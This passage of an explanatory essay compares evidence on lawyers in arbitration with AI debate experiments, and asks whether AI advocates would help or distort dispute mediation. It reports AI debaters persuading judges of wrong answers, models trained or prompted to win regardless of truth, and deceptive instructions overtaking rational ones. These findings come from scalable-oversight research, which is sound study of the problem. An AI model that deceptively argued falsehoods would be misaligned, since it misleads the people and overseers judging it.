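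Some New Jersey parties may have won more often because they made more moderate offers. Ashenfelter and colleagues accounted for this in the 620 cases with complete offers and found that a lawyer still raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. That was equivalent to shifting the arbitrator's preferred pay rise by 2.1 percentage points for a union and 2.5 for an employer. With legal fees of around $5,000 for the union and up to $15,000 for the employer, they estimated that hiring a lawyer would pay for itself in a bargaining unit of only five to ten employees.

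The parties' behaviour also changed in the direction the model predicts. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% between 1990 and 1995, and by the end of the period each side used a lawyer about 90% of the time. Employers had been slower to start using lawyers. In years when they narrowed the gap with the unions in lawyer use by 10 percentage points, they won about 4.7 percentage points more of the cases.

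Between 1978 and 1983, employers with lawyers made offers about 0.6 percentage points closer to the union's, perhaps because the lawyers talked them out of unrealistic positions. Ashenfelter and colleagues found no such effect in later years, and none for unions at any time.

The Pittsburgh figures fit the dilemma less well after legal fees are deducted. Against an unrepresented defendant, a plaintiff who paid a lawyer a third of the award would keep 55% of the claim, compared with 60% without a lawyer. Against a represented defendant, the plaintiff would keep 43% with a lawyer and 24% without one. At that fee, hiring a lawyer was worthwhile mainly when the defendant also had one.

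### The parties chose when to hire

Parties choose whether to hire a lawyer, and lawyers may turn down weak cases, so some of the apparent effect of lawyers could come from having a good case. Ashenfelter and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is less serious for wages, where a lawyer can strengthen a client's position by advising a more reasonable offer. It is more serious for custody, because nearly all the mothers wanted their children to live with them, while a father who hired a lawyer may simply have wanted custody more than other fathers did.

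They cite three studies that randomly offered counsel, one to juveniles facing delinquency findings, one to tenants, and one to people appealing to administrative judges. They say these studies tend to find that counsel helps, though only modestly in the administrative appeals. This supports the first half of the dilemma, that a party gains by having an advocate. The studies randomised the offer to only one side, so they are much weaker evidence on whether the effects of two advocates cancel out.

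That second half relies on comparing disputes in which both parties chose lawyers with disputes in which neither did, and the two groups may differ in other ways. In New Jersey, the unrepresented pairs probably came disproportionately from the early years. There were also only 61 of them, so the 4-point difference between 41% and 45% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The data are consistent with the two lawyers' effects canceling exactly on average, but also with a moderate advantage to one side.

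Win rates also cannot show that the two sides' advocates cancel each other out in individual cases. Ashenfelter and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that results are probably less variable when both sides have expert advocates, because the arbitrator gets more information. If each advocate mainly added noise, results would be more variable.

### When one lawyer is better

Counting lawyers treats them all as equal. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Galanter argued that frequent litigants have a lasting advantage over one-time litigants. An insurer knows the procedure, spreads its costs over thousands of cases, and can choose which ones to fight based on how they might shape future rules. Galanter called his claims speculative. Katz regarded his own result about unit costs as formal confirmation of Galanter's argument, since a party with cheaper arguments, or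 more at stake in the same case, is more likely to win.

Unequal costs are not always bad in contest models. *In Litigation* (Zhou, 2007) finds that a moderate inequality may improve access to justice, and that the order in which the parties act can magnify or reduce its effect. In the drainage example, a small cost advantage for the party in the right would make the correct result more likely, but nothing ensures that the advantage goes to that party.

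The effect of a better lawyer is hard to measure because good lawyers may attract good cases. Some courts assign lawyers in rotation, which avoids this problem. In Travis County, Texas, poor defendants get the next eligible lawyer on an alphabetical list, so the match is close to random for cases filed in the same court on the same date (Mikdash and Oh 2025). Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) use near-random assignment in a large Texas county to estimate how much each lawyer adds to the chance that a misdemeanour case is dismissed.

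*The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) took the same approach to felony cases in Las Vegas, where the public defender's office assigned its lawyers at random. A follow-up, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008), found that the case, the defendant and the lawyer together explained twice as much of the variation in sentence length as the case and the defendant alone. Lawyers with longer service got better results, but the law school they had attended made no detectable difference.

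These differences appeared even though the prosecution had lawyers too, and they arose among colleagues in one office, where differences in resources were probably small. They are therefore better evidence than the New Jersey win rates that a second advocate doesn't simply neutralise the first. But they are not a clean measure of persuasion. Abrams and Yoon found signs that part of the difference in sentences came from plea bargaining, in which a defence lawyer negotiates with the prosecutor and may never have to persuade a judge.

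### Advocates that anyone can buy

AI advocates would probably extend the prisoner's dilemma to disputes too small for lawyers. A Pittsburgh plaintiff facing an unrepresented defendant had little reason to give up a third of the award to a lawyer. If an AI advocate had the same effect as a lawyer for 1% of the claim, that plaintiff would keep 81% instead of 60%, and the defendant would have an equally strong reason to buy one. AI advocates may not have effects that large, but at that price even a small effect would be worth paying for.

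An agreement not to use AI advocates would also be harder to keep than an agreement not to hire lawyers. In New Jersey, each side could see at successive meetings whether the other had hired a lawyer, and could then hire its own. A ban on lawyers is also easy to enforce at a hearing. But a homeowner who promises not to use a language model can use one at home without the builder seeing, and the builder, knowing this, has little reason to keep his own promise.

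Even when both parties buy the same model, the party with richer files, or the one better at spotting the model's mistakes, gets more from each dollar. In the contest formula, tripling the persuasive argument an advocate produces per dollar has the same effect as cutting its price to a third, so either a better model or a cheaper one could produce the increase from 40% to 67%.

When the parties use different models, the gap in the quality of their advocacy could be more systematic than it is among lawyers. A weak model has the same weaknesses in every case where someone uses it, while a weak public defender harms only their own clients. This matters most if one kind of party mostly relies on the free version.

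Galanter's argument may apply to both sides. An insurer that uses AI on thousands of claims can spend heavily on learning what works with a particular mediator, because the cost per claim is tiny. A company that sells AI advocates to homeowners can do the same, even if each customer has only one dispute. One-time litigants could then buy some of the experience that used to belong to repeat players, if a company finds it profitable to sell.

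The mediator's rules could limit how much each party submits. If costs fall to a tenth for both parties but neither may submit more than 24 units, each pays 2.4 instead of 24, and the builder's chance is still 40%. If only the builder's costs fell, to a third, the same limit would remove his advantage, because he could no longer submit more than the homeowner and her best choice would be to match him at 24. But a page limit restricts only what a party files, not how many drafts it tests and discards first, so a party with a cheaper or better model could still use its advantage to choose which 24 units the mediator reads.

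## Debate experiments comparing one advocate with two

Experiments on AI debate use questions with known answers, so they can show whether a second advocate helps a judge get the answer right. Records of human arbitration can't show this because they don't establish which side deserved to win. Researchers designed the experiments to study how people might supervise AI systems, not how to settle disputes, but both involve advocates arguing before a judge.

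### Debate as a way of checking AI

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using debate to train AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Each debater answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth, because an opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

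The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a point that the judge can check. Suppose the builder bills for work on 64 days, and the homeowner's advocate says the total is too high. The builder's advocate must give a subtotal for each half of the period, and the mediator checks that the two add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one subtotal is false too, and the homeowner's advocate picks that half. After six halvings they are arguing about a single day, which the mediator can compare with the timesheet. Irving and colleagues give a similar example about counting prime numbers. They show that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fairly quick checks could settle much harder questions by hearing a debate than by checking one side's argument alone (in complexity theory, problems in PSPACE rather than only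 those in NP). But the homeowner's advocate has to know which half is false, and may not if only the builder has the site diary.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits and no language. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not fake. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to one wrong digit at the start. This is an argument for making each party state its case before it sees the other's evidence.

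In the original proposal, the debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues contrasted this with legal argument, where somebody has to defend each side. Most later experiments assign the debaters opposite answers, which makes the experiments more like a dispute.

### What consultancy measures

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single advocate who argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time. The difference in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy shows how much an opponent helps them avoid being misled by a single advocate.

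*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to the ordinary use of a chatbot, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Consultancy is a harsh test of chatbots, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and a good chatbot is wrong much less often. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, thought it was probably a weak baseline for this reason. Consultancy is a fairer model of a dispute, where an advocate argues for its client whether or not the client is right. However, comparing consultancy with debate doesn't show whether either is better than letting the judge decide without advocates.

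### Human debaters and hidden stories

Michael and colleagues used hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The advocates had the full story. The judge was always human and saw only their arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. In a debate, both sides wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns replying. The judge could ask questions in each round, stated how likely each answer was, and decided when to stop. A consultant, who argued alone, had twice as much space per turn so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

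Nineteen people took part, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In some sessions GPT-4 replaced the human advocates.

| Advocates | Judge's accuracy in consultancy | Judge's accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74% (96 sessions) | 84% (154 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 80% (76 sessions) | 78% (87 sessions) |

With human advocates, adding a second one raised judges' accuracy from 74% to 84%, a statistically significant difference. When a lone advocate argued for the wrong answer, judges chose it 40% of the time. If lone advocates argued for right and wrong answers equally often, the 74% average implies that judges were correct about 88% of the time when the advocate was right. Adding an opponent would then raise accuracy from 60% to 84% when the first advocate is wrong, and lower it from 88% to 84% when the first advocate is right.

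The errors show why the opponent helped. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debate, the honest debater could supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, they had failed to present something important.

Adding GPT-4 as a second advocate made no difference to judges' accuracy, probably because it was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the right one. The comparison using human advocates is limited because Michael and colleagues did not randomly assign sessions to debate or consultancy (a single advocate) throughout. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over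 that period, which they only partially checked for.

These judges began with almost no information. In 91% of the debates, they initially gave each answer between a 45% and 55% chance of being correct. Almost any honest advocate could help them, so the experiment cannot show how two advocates would affect a judge who has already read the file.

### Two advocates compared with none

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested that by adding judges who answered without any advocate. All the judges were language models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also played the advocates. The nine tasks had 128 questions each. In three, only the advocates could read the article the questions were about. In five, the judge and the advocates had the same text, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. The last task used images.

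Debate produced more accurate decisions than consultancy across all three groups of tasks. It compared less favourably with having no advocates, as the next table shows.

| Judge | Debate against no advocates, article hidden | Debate against no advocates, same text for all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
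| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The image task showed no clear difference either. When Kenton and colleagues let the judges read the hidden articles, every judge did better with the full articles alone than with debaters quoting extracts. This suggests that advocates help a mediator most with facts it could not otherwise find, and that a mediator does better reading an exhibit than reading two arguments about it.

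A correct rebuttal is also not enough if the judge can't follow it. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic questions that their strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

In another comparison, the first advocate argued for the answer it would have given if asked directly. On the tasks with shared text, that answer was right 84% of the time. Alone, this advocate persuaded the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting correct ones. The 2023 figures imply the same trade-off.

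Kenton and colleagues also gave five advocates Elo ratings, skill scores computed from wins and losses against opponents. Every advocate was more persuasive when defending the right answer. Debates between higher-rated advocates led to only slightly more accurate decisions, and mainly when the judge could not see the article. The effect was smaller than in an earlier study by Khan and colleagues, who had optimised debaters to persuade.

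Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Researchers have since found that lone AI advocates can mislead people badly, and have begun to identify which judges benefit from hearing an opposing advocate.

### A lone advocate on contested claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already had opinions. They recruited 34 participants with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played all the advocates and could cite reference sources. Each participant gave a verdict before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy.

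Combining the results that Rahman and colleagues report for each type of session gives the following accuracies.

| Advocates | Sessions | First verdict correct | Final verdict correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| One, arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Two | 448 | 63% | 70% |

The consultancies, which had only one advocate, resemble the New Jersey wage disputes, where either side did much better when it alone had a lawyer. Average accuracy across all the consultancies barely changed, from 61% to 60%, but there were large changes in both directions. In 140 sessions, the participant started with the correct verdict and the consultant argued against it. Only 49% of those sessions ended with the correct verdict, and the figure was 40% for participants with mainstream views.

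In debate, most of this damage disappeared, and accuracy rose by 7 percentage points. The advocates therefore gave participants useful information on balance, rather than just offsetting each other, although 30% of the final verdicts were still wrong.

GPT-4o misled these participants far more often than GPT-4 had misled judges in 2023. The newer model may have been better at arguing for falsehoods, but the tasks differed too much for the comparison to show that.

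Language models also judged the claims better with two advocates than with one. GPT-4o reached 69.8% with debate, and the small Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.7%, 19 points higher than it did with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also ran model judges on climate claims to test whether the findings applied beyond Covid.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions that predict whether a second advocate will help. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem and argues that it is correct. In debate, the same strong model also acts as a critic. The critic reads the solution, decides whether to agree, and argues for that view. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the full problem and solution, so the critic has no hidden evidence to reveal.

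The problems were 976 programming tasks, with test cases for checking solutions, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few grids and apply it to a new one. Because a judge could get high accuracy by approving everything, Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which averages a score for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and a score for how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions were correct, a judge who approved them all would have an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%.

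The table shows how much the critic changed that score and how often the judge did its own checking. The checking rates come from reviews of transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
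| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The critic helped in the three of five pairings where it was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain by listening. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that alone was not enough for the critic to help.

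Where the critic helped, judges also treated its objections as claims to check. For example, a critic might supply an input on which the program would fail, and the judge could work through the code to see whether it did. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, judges tended to summarise the disagreement as if it were testimony, and they did less checking of their own than when they heard only the proposer. A model mediator given two confident submissions could likewise describe the parties' positions accurately without checking the timesheet.

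The critic helped mostly by leading judges to reject bad solutions. In the three successful pairings, it cut the rate at which judges approved incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the rate at which they rejected correct ones. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant on the proposer's side still produced worse results than debate.

Later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. When Elasky and colleagues removed them and kept only the critic's opening, the three successful judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one. A mediation service might therefore get most of the benefit from one answer by each party, at least where a single objection can be decisive.

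Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. In their data, a better critic and a judge who checks always occurred together, so we can't separate their effects. The size of the benefit also depends on the prompt. A simpler prompt reduced the gain for Qwen3.5-35B from 14 points to 7.3.

A larger obstacle to applying the result to disputes is that this critic was free to agree. Suppose that 65% of solutions are correct, and that a critic rejects 85% of the incorrect ones and 15% of the correct ones. Once the critic rejects a solution, the chance that it is correct falls to 25%, even before the judge reads the critic's reasons. The homeowner's advocate always opposes the builder's claim, so the mediator learns nothing from the disagreement itself. The mediator can learn only from the advocate's reasons, and only if it can check them. Elasky and colleagues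 say that their test for when a critic helps does not transfer cleanly to debates with assigned positions.

### Newer judges and assigned positions

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) kept the assigned positions and used more recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether mirror life raised safety concerns. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and there was no hidden text. The judges answered before and after the debate.

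Human accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with two advocates but did not change significantly with one (51% to 49%). The researchers had balanced the sample so that about half the participants held a false general belief about the topic, which left many mistakes that debate could correct.

Model judges started from much higher accuracies, and the results were mixed.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
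|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. A lone consultant lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84% to 77%, and adding a second advocate did not clearly restore it. This is an exception in these experiments, where two advocates usually produce better decisions than one. Whether two are better than none depends much more on the judge and what it already knows.

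Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The model judges' training data probably included many of the relevant facts, so the debaters had little to add. A private dispute is closer to the hidden-story experiments, where debate did well, because a model mediator's training data would not show whether the homeowner approved the drains. Once the "go ahead" email is in the file, though, the mediator can read it, and the dispute is closer to the tasks with shared text, where two advocates sometimes made a capable judge worse.

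### How disputes differ from these experiments

All these experiments score the judge against a known correct answer. In a dispute, there may be a correct answer to whether the homeowner sent an email, but not to what a fair price for the drains would be. The judge's accuracy in these experiments is therefore weak evidence of how advocates affect judgements about what is fair.

The debaters were also well matched, and in most of the AI experiments they were the same model. Michael and colleagues saw this as an advantage over litigation, where differences in skill between lawyers can distort the outcome. A laboratory supervising its own AI can put identical models on both sides, but the parties to a dispute choose their own advocates. The main comparisons here cannot show what happens when one party chooses a better advocate than the other.

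Equal access to the evidence may matter just as much. In the story experiments, both debaters had the entire text and the judge could trust every marked quotation, so either debater could expose a misleading extract by quoting the next sentence. The homeowner's advocate cannot do that with the builder's site diary because it does not have the diary. When only the builder's records can prove a fact, the mediator is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy, who hears from only one advocate.

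Nearly all the AI debaters were general-purpose models instructed to argue a side. Kenton and colleagues note that training rewards honesty in such models, which may handicap them when they defend a wrong answer. Some of the truth advantage in these results could therefore come from the models being bad at defending wrong answers, and a company that sells AI advocates has a commercial reason to remove that handicap.

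## Debate experiments on persuasive skill and unequal debaters

An advocate may be persuasive because it finds better evidence, or because it can make any case sound good. If persuasiveness comes mostly from evidence, stronger advocates on both sides should lead to more accurate decisions. But a party in a dispute buys a better advocate to beat the other party's, and an advantage on one side may affect accuracy quite differently. Debate researchers have mostly measured what happens when both debaters improve together, though some of their results also show what happens when only one does.

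### How to make a debater more persuasive

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hidden-story questions like those of Michael and colleagues. Two AI debaters each made three arguments of up to 150 words, and software again marked the genuine quotations. The models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the exact figures are of historical interest, but few experiments have varied debaters' skill so systematically.

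Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive in two ways. In best-of-N selection, a debater wrote several drafts and GPT-4-Turbo, which could not read the story, chose one. It scored each draft beside a dummy reply in which the opponent simply claimed to be right. GPT-4-Turbo also judged the debates, so in effect the mediator helped the debaters choose their arguments. In critique and refinement, another model read the story and wrote N criticisms of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised its argument accordingly. Best-of-N worked better, though for GPT-4-Turbo the gains stopped at about 16 drafts.

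To compare the results, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four models with different numbers of drafts and critiques. Each debater met four others. A match covered 291 questions, and the two debaters argued each question twice, swapping answers in between. The Elo ratings come from this formula, where E1 and E2 are the two debaters' ratings:

debater 1's average win rate = 1 / [1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400)]

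Debaters with equal Elo ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% win rate, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that best predicted all 40 match results. They then fitted two more ratings for each debater, one for arguing right answers and one for wrong answers. The difference between those two ratings is the truth advantage.

### When both debaters improve

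The models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The higher the debater's rating, the more often the judge chose correctly.

The next table gives the accuracy of judges when GPT-4-Turbo, choosing the best of 16 drafts, played the advocates.

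| Judge | No advocates | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Persuasive skill had the opposite effect when there was only one advocate. The judge's accuracy fell as lone consultants chose from more drafts, because the extra drafts improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned to argue well for the truth, so choosing among drafts left more room to improve their arguments for wrong answers. The presence of an opponent can therefore change whether more persuasive advocacy makes the judge more or less accurate.

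This depended heavily on quotations that the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the judge saw only the prose and rose well above its level with both when the judge saw only the quotations, so the prose was helping the wrong side. Higher-rated debaters also used more genuine quotations. In the drainage dispute, this favours a mediator that works from the "go ahead" email and gives little weight to what either advocate writes about it.

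The benefit also depended on information being hidden from the judge. In separate tests of general knowledge and reasoning, where GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge, debate did worse than simpler ways of asking GPT-4 on nine of ten tasks. Kenton and colleagues' mixed results when the judge could read the same text as the debaters also suggest this.

### When only one debater improves

The tournament also matched unequal debaters. GPT-4-Turbo judged the original tournament, and two other models later judged the same transcripts. Here are the win rates for five pairings, averaged over both answers.

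| First debater | Second debater | First wins, GPT-3.5-Turbo judging | First wins, Claude 2.1 judging | First wins, GPT-4-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 8 | 69.6% | 74.7% | 81.9% |
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | 70.5% | 78.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | 64.3% | 72.8% | 77.4% |
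| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Claude 2.1, best of 16 | 54.9% | 56.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 50.3% | 49.1% | 49.5% |

In the third row, both debaters are the same model, and one wins 77.4% of the time because it wrote more drafts and chose among them. Two parties who buy the same AI system can therefore be badly mismatched if one runs it longer. The fourth row pairs leading models of the time from different companies, each with 16 drafts, and the result is close to even. The last row shows that extra drafts eventually stop helping, which limits what a richer party can gain this way.

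In each of the first three rows, the stronger debater won most often before GPT-4-Turbo, the most accurate judge, and least often before GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues explain that a capable judge rewards skill more because it is better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Another possible reason is that GPT-4-Turbo had scored the debaters' drafts, so they had practised on that judge and not on the others.

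For a party with the weaker advocate, the most important figure is how often a strong debater with the wrong answer beats a weak one with the right answer. Khan and colleagues did not report this directly, because their table of win rates does not separate wins with the right answer from wins with the wrong one. We can still estimate a range if we assume that each win rate gives equal weight to both ways of assigning the answers, as their method implies. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.9% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Even if it won every debate in which it had the right answer, it must have won 63.8% of those in which it had the wrong one to reach that average. If having the right answer helped at all, the true figure is between 64% and 82%.

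The Elo formula gives a rough estimate within that range. When two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated, the judge was right 76% of the time, which corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 Elo points. With the same truth advantage in the unequal pairing, GPT-4-Turbo would have won about 96% of debates when it was right and 68% when it was wrong. The 68% figure may be too low, because weaker debaters had a smaller truth advantage.

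By the same reasoning, Claude 2.1 with 16 critiques won at least 73% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo with a single draft when Claude defended the wrong answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts won at least 55% of the time when it defended the wrong answer against its own single drafts. Defending the correct answer helped in this experiment, but not enough to protect a party whose advocate was much weaker.

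Accuracy is also lower when the debaters are unequal. When GPT-4-Turbo debated GPT-3.5-Turbo, the judge was right in at most 68% of debates. That upper limit assumes the judge was right every time the stronger debater defended the correct answer, and it counts the 36% of other debates that the judge got right. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo led to 76% accuracy, although on different questions. So "more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers" is a fair summary of matched debates, but it does not follow that answers improve when only one party upgrades its advocate.

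The human judges' mistakes fit this account. They chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and in 67% of those mistaken decisions, the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations. Often that debater had failed to use a sentence in the story that would have settled the question. The homeowner's advocate could lose the same way by overlooking the second contractor's opinion on page 40 of the file.

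Persuasive skill is also partly specific to the judge. Khan and colleagues tested two lower-rated debaters with human judges, who were about equally accurate with both, although model judges had rated one 139 points above the other. When a different model, GPT-4-Base, chose the drafts, GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the number of drafts. A party that rehearses before a different mediator from the one it will face may therefore gain less from the practice.

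In matched debates, taking the majority of three judgements from GPT-4-Turbo cut its errors by 19%. A mediation service could do this cheaply, but it would mainly remove the mediator's randomness. If one side's submission is more persuasive every time the mediator reads it, a majority vote will favour that side even more reliably.

### Training a model to win

Best-of-N selection leaves the model itself unchanged. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about hidden stories. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The debate continued from each, and the judge's confidence at the end showed which speech had worked better. Training then made the model more likely to write speeches like the better one. The reward depended only on the judge's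 confidence, not on which answer was right. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had adjusted using human verdicts, partly because the standard version agreed with lone consultants 72% of the time.

Arnesen and colleagues found that their fully trained model beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. The judge was right 4 percentage points more often when the trained model debated a copy of itself than when the starting version did. A client gains a great deal from being the only one with the trained advocate, while the decision becomes slightly more accurate if both clients have it. The 82.5% win rate doesn't measure how often the trained model won when arguing for the wrong answer, because they decided each win by averaging the judge's confidence over two debates, with the models swapping sides.

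They also trained a lone consultant. It became more convincing, with its success rate rising from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. By the end of training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as at the start. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first.

The consultant's skill also transferred less well to another judge. Arnesen and colleagues found that the correlation between win rates with the judge used in training and win rates with GPT-4o as judge was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultant had learned tricks that worked on one judge. A party that tests its drafts on a model mediator without a serious opposing submission is in the consultant's position, and may learn more about the mediator's quirks than about its own case.

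Four versions of the experiment show where the benefit of a second advocate came from:

| What the judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One advocate's speeches | 68% |
| Speeches for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Speeches for both answers together, written without seeing the other side's | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

Most of the gain came from the judge seeing evidence for both answers and comparing it directly. Replies added only 2 points, and the judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no room for replies, as after two-turn debates. Either these debaters were bad at rebuttal or the judge made little use of it. This is a problem for the theory of debate, which relies on one side exposing the other's lies. It is less of a problem for a service like the AI Arbitrator, where putting both parties' evidence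 side by side may provide much of the benefit.

Arnesen and colleagues warn that even stronger models might find ways to confuse the judge. Their trained debater was small, and a company with a larger model and more computing power could presumably train a more persuasive advocate.

### Selecting for persuasion or for truth

If persuasion and truth conflict, debaters selected for truth should help a judge more than debaters selected for winning. Reedi tested this in a bachelor's thesis, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*. A related paper, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), also tested it.

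The experiments improved written instructions for debaters and left the models unchanged. Reedi began with 35 sets of instructions in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Debaters using these instructions competed in tournaments of debates about hidden stories. After each tournament, Reedi removed the lower-rated half of almost every family, and a language model wrote new variants of the remaining instructions. This process ran for 20 generations.

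*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* compared two ways of selecting instructions for debaters. When selecting for persuasion, a set of instructions earned points by winning its own debates. When selecting for truth, both opposing debaters earned points if the judge chose the right answer. Reedi then tested the surviving instructions on questions not used in the selection. Accuracy usually drops on new questions, but the drop was up to 13.94% smaller for instructions selected for persuasion, and their accuracy on those questions matched or exceeded that of instructions selected for truth.

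This is some evidence that competition produces useful arguments, but the comparison is less favourable to persuasion than it looks. A team selected for truth can score well if the debater with the wrong answer argues badly on purpose, which may work on a few familiar questions and fail on others. No client in a real dispute would hire an advocate who did this. The experiments also used between 3 and 100 questions, and a smaller drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

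A further doubt comes from one run in which rational instructions led for most of the 20 generations but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. This was a single run with a small model, and in another run Reedi found a strong correlation (0.89) between persuasive skill and accuracy on new questions. Still, selecting for wins did not eliminate deception, and a commercial developer would have no reason to stop before deceptive instructions took the lead.

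### Stronger mediators and stronger advocates

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to whether a mediator can keep up as both parties' advocates improve. It examines how success in debate changes with a model's general ability, measured by public chatbot ratings. The researchers gave models one Elo rating as debaters trying to mislead a judge and another as judges trying to find the right answer.

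On questions about common misconceptions, the debater rating stayed roughly flat as general ability rose, while the judge rating increased. Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On a fourth set, both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues expected the flat debater ratings because debaters work against each other. But their method rates debaters against judges and does not show which of two unequal debaters would win.

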